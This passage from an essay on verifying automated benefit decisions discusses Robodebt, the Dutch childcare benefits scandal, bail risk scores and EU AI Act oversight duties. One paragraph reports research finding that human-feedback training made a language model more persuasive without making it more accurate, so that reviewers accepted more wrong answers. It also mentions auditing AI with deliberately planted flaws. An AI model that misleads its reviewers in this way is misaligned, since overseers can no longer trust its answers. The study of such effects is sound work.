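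The arrangement still has advantages over a company's report on itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo's staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers would therefore have some idea of what was missing. Common rules may also follow, since thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

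### What the office would have to demand

To verify a system that decides late applications, the office would have to meet six requirements. They are listed in this order because the office must decide what counts as a failure before anyone can design a test or plant a flaw.

1. The office fixes the target before it sees any results. It writes down which decisions would be failures and whose judgment settles the doubtful ones. It can do this now for dates, documents and any hardship its policy defines. Where caseworkers disagree about mercy, it can fix only a procedure, such as a vote by an appeal panel.

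2. It tests the system on representative files and on altered ones. Past applications provide the former, and caseworkers can make the latter by changing one fact at a time. This is possible now, though rare groups need extra files and nobody can supply the excuses that haven't occurred to anyone.

3. It tests reasons as well as verdicts, by changing the fact that the system gives as its reason and seeing whether the decision changes. This is possible now and can expose a false reason, though no method yet establishes the real reason for every decision.

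4. Its auditors prove themselves on known flaws. The supplier could plant a bias against applicants who complain, mix the biased models with sound ones, and count both the flaws found and the false alarms. An office could arrange this now with a willing supplier, but in AuditBench even the best tool left the agent without the answer in 42 per cent of runs.

5. Independent people get enough access to check the supplier's claims, including its training data and its records of past failures. Nothing technical prevents this. It depends on what suppliers will agree to or what the law requires, and a single benefits office has much less bargaining power than a government.

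6. The office keeps checking after release. It can start now by drawing 300 decisions at random every month and having caseworkers decide the same files without seeing the system's answers. If they find no clear failure in a year, the 3,600 files support a bound of one in 1,200. If the supplier replaces the model in June, the count has to start again.

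## Do people and institutions catch the errors?

Testing a system achieves little unless somebody acts on the results. In welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, people pointed out serious errors years before their governments corrected them. Official inquiries later documented both cases in detail.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview from the royal commission that investigated it. The Department of Human Services compared what people had said they earned while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, a computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period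 the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. The department then recalculated the person's benefits and demanded the difference.

Suppose a woman works from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year, and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In January she gives up work to study, and receives a benefit of A$400 in each of the other 13. To keep the sums simple, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in that fortnight. Averaging gives:

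Income per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

Benefit due per fortnight: 400 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 0

| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$400 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid over 13 fortnights | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her debt to A$5,720. Yet she reported her income truthfully, and the tax office's total for the year is correct.

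Much the same happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a financial year and then became a student. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government claimed she owed A$2,754, wrote to her at an old address, and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. The government reduced the debt to A$1.48 after she went to court, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

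Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the department's data for the royal commission. He reports in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3 per cent for youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments.

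An algorithm can be easy to understand and still leave out the consideration that matters most. This algorithm mainly divided one number by another, so nobody needed interpretability research to understand it. But Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they would get help when they had little or nothing coming in. Averaging discarded that information, so the algorithm was unfaithful to the law's purpose.

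The department could have explained the calculation in a sentence, but the debt notices didn't explain it, so its simplicity didn't help most of the people it affected.

### Taking people out of the process

When the department matched incomes in the past, it sent about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year to compliance officers, who checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. An officer who phoned the student in the example would have learned within minutes that she had stopped work in December.

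Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, and the expected savings depended on using as few staff as possible. They left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In early trials, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. When people did not respond, the department used their averaged income, although many had moved house or had stopped reading messages from an agency they no longer dealt with. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

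In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Many described hardship, anxiety and shame at being called welfare cheats. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded payment of a debt she says he did not owe.

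### Why the warnings failed

The scheme's critics included some of the government's own lawyers. The royal commission's account gives this sequence:

| When | Who objected to averaging | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy | Left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations | Defended the scheme and attacked people who complained |
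| Before mid-2018 | Several members of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals | Corrected the individual cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm it had asked for advice | Left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The simple arithmetic helped critics work out what was wrong and explain it publicly within months of the full launch in September 2016. It took almost three more years to stop the scheme because officials and ministers had reasons to keep it. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and a change in the law to allow averaging would have met opposition in parliament.

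Some officials also deceived the people who were supposed to check them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and accepted that it followed the law. Ministers then cited his report against critics for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

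The judge in the 2021 case had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The later inquiries could demand documents and question witnesses. Their findings suggest that both explanations are partly right, since much of the scheme came from haste and indifference, but deception helped keep it going.

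Members of the appeals tribunal decided several times that an average could not prove a debt. Those decisions should have been harder for the department to get around, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so later applicants couldn't cite them. When someone won, the department recalculated that person's debt and kept using the same method for everyone else. It also tried to avoid a ruling in the first Federal Court challenge by recalculating that applicant's debt to zero.

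By 2026 the robodebt scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026). In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and people who choose an individual assessment should start being paid in mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt went wrong partly because the government removed people from the process. In the Netherlands, officials and judges remained involved, but families still suffered for years.

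The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that a wrongly completed form or an underpaid personal contribution was enough for the office to consider a parent a fraudster.

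Suppose a family received a childcare allowance of €10,000 and should have paid €1,000 of the bill itself, but could prove that it paid only €900. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family had to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have recovered a small part of it.

The tax office mainly automated the selection of people to investigate. It used risk profiles for this, and NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) reports that dual nationality was one of the criteria.

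Risk scoring made the strict rule fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 families, and 10 per cent of each have made a small mistake. If the office checks 50 families from one group and 200 from the other, it will typically order 5 in the first group and 20 in the second to repay everything. An official who looked only at those totals might conclude that the second group cheats four times as often, and give it an even higher risk score.

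A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that flawed laws had removed the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes (summarised in *Blind voor mens en recht*, Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). It also found that money recovered from parents gave agencies an incentive to look for fraud where there was none. The inquiry blamed cabinet, parliament and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns persisted.

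DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a family whose debt penalties increased from €30,000 to €170,000. The authorities took two daughters into care. Counts of the children removed from affected families range from just over 1,600 to 3,104. DutchNews.nl's *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) reports on a committee that spoke to 35 children and 61 parents, all volunteers. The committee concluded that earlier help with the effects of the accusations would have kept these children out of care.

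The National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of more than 200 families in 2017. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required full repayment, so judges who could see what a decision would do to a family believed they could not soften it. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A benefits office that puts a caseworker between its software and its applicants could repeat this failure. She may know that an applicant missed the deadline while in hospital, but she can't correct the refusal if her instructions allow no exceptions.

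### When judges overrule a risk score

Many courts in the United States give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Judges are free to disagree with the score when they decide whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail.

For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past bail decisions in New York City. In their simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

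A judge who sees the algorithm's score might still improve on it, since she can also hear from the defendant and the lawyers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using data from one American city. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. They also found that the remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

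A court that could reliably identify its best judges could therefore improve its predictions by letting only them overrule the score. But this would still treat every override as an attempt at prediction, when judges sometimes overrule the score for other reasons.

Suppose two defendants each have a score that puts their chance of missing their hearing at 30 per cent, and the recommendation for both is jail. One judge releases a well-dressed man because she thinks his real chance is only 10 per cent. If such men miss 30 per cent of their hearings, she has made an error. Another judge accepts the 30 per cent figure but releases a woman because jail would separate her from her newborn baby, a harm the score wasn't designed to measure. If the woman then misses her hearing, the release will count against the judge in the record, although the judge made no mistake about the risk.

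*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines criminal sentencing in Virginia, where the state's risk scores rated young people as more dangerous because they are more likely to reoffend. Judges still tended to be lenient with them, in keeping with a long tradition of regarding young offenders as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac warn that such conflicts of purpose may have led earlier studies to exaggerate how often judges predict badly.

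A lenient override can still be unwise. A judge may, for example, excuse youth more readily in defendants who remind her of her own children. But a court can't tell a mistaken prediction from a deliberate value judgment if it records only the decision and what the defendant did afterwards. It could ask judges who overrule a score to write down their own estimate of the risk and their reasons for departing from the recommendation. The court could then check the estimates against outcomes, and lawyers and appeal judges could argue about the reasons.

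### Can a person supervise the system?

A "human in the loop" is also less independent of the system than the phrase suggests. Kentucky gave bail judges algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others, and Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this difference to isolate the recommendations' effect. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same, so the judges were responding to more than new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who followed the recommendation may expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

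Public pressure may not make judges use algorithmic predictions better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants when their own re-election votes were close. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

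In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviews such policies and concludes that most research finds people unable to provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that the policies promise. He also argues that the policies give agencies a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable.

Human oversight can make decisions worse. Suppose the benefits office's system decides 10,000 late applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and catches half the errors, but she also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions. The office ends up with 248 errors instead of 100: 50 that she missed and 198 that she introduced. To improve on the system alone, she would have to overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 200.

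A reviewer's task becomes harder when the system writes persuasive reasons. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge a language model's answers to reading and programming questions. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks, and people accepted more of its wrong answers. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, which may leave a reviewer with less practice at finding them.

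Green's criticism applies best to a person who approves finished decisions. Other human roles look more promising. A caseworker could decide a random sample of files before she sees the system's answers, or call people before the office refuses them. Either task gives her information that the system did not supply. Compliance officers had this advantage before Robodebt, because they asked the person and the employer what had happened instead of judging whether the computer's answer looked plausible.

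### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or stop it. Systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits count as high-risk. The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, and for systems of this kind they now start on 2 December 2027.

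Article 86 lets people demand a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This is narrower than the moral right to an explanation that Vredenburgh defends.

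Data protection law already gives people a related right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

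An opaque model could satisfy part of this. Without reading the model's weights, the office can run the hospital patient's file again with the letter removed, or with an earlier date on the form, and tell her truthfully whether the decision changes.

But a credit score may use a few dozen facts, while a letter can be changed in an unlimited number of ways. The office might find that removing the letter makes no difference and still not know what led to the refusal. It would then have trouble stating the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires. If a caseworker made the decision herself and used the model only to summarise the file, she could give her own reasons, though she might not know how much the summary had shaped them. A model whose decisions the office can't explain in either way should not decide such applications, at least if the court's standard is to have any effect.

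Article 14 may be easier to comply with formally. It requires overseers to understand what a system can and can't do, which they can learn largely from tests. It doesn't explicitly require an explanation of the system's internal computation. The bail studies suggest that an office could meet these requirements and train its staff carefully, and the staff could still overturn the wrong decisions.

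### Making one appeal count for everyone

Neither explanation nor oversight would have been enough to stop Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments explain the process in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed creating a body to audit automated decisions and publishing important decisions from the first level of appeal. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

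Publishing appeal decisions would make it harder for a program like Robodebt to continue after losing appeals. Correcting one file may be enough when a caseworker made the error, but a program that made it has probably made the same error in every similar file. If the woman who was in hospital wins her appeal, the benefits office should have to find out why the system refused her, search its records for other people refused for the same reason, and reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal.
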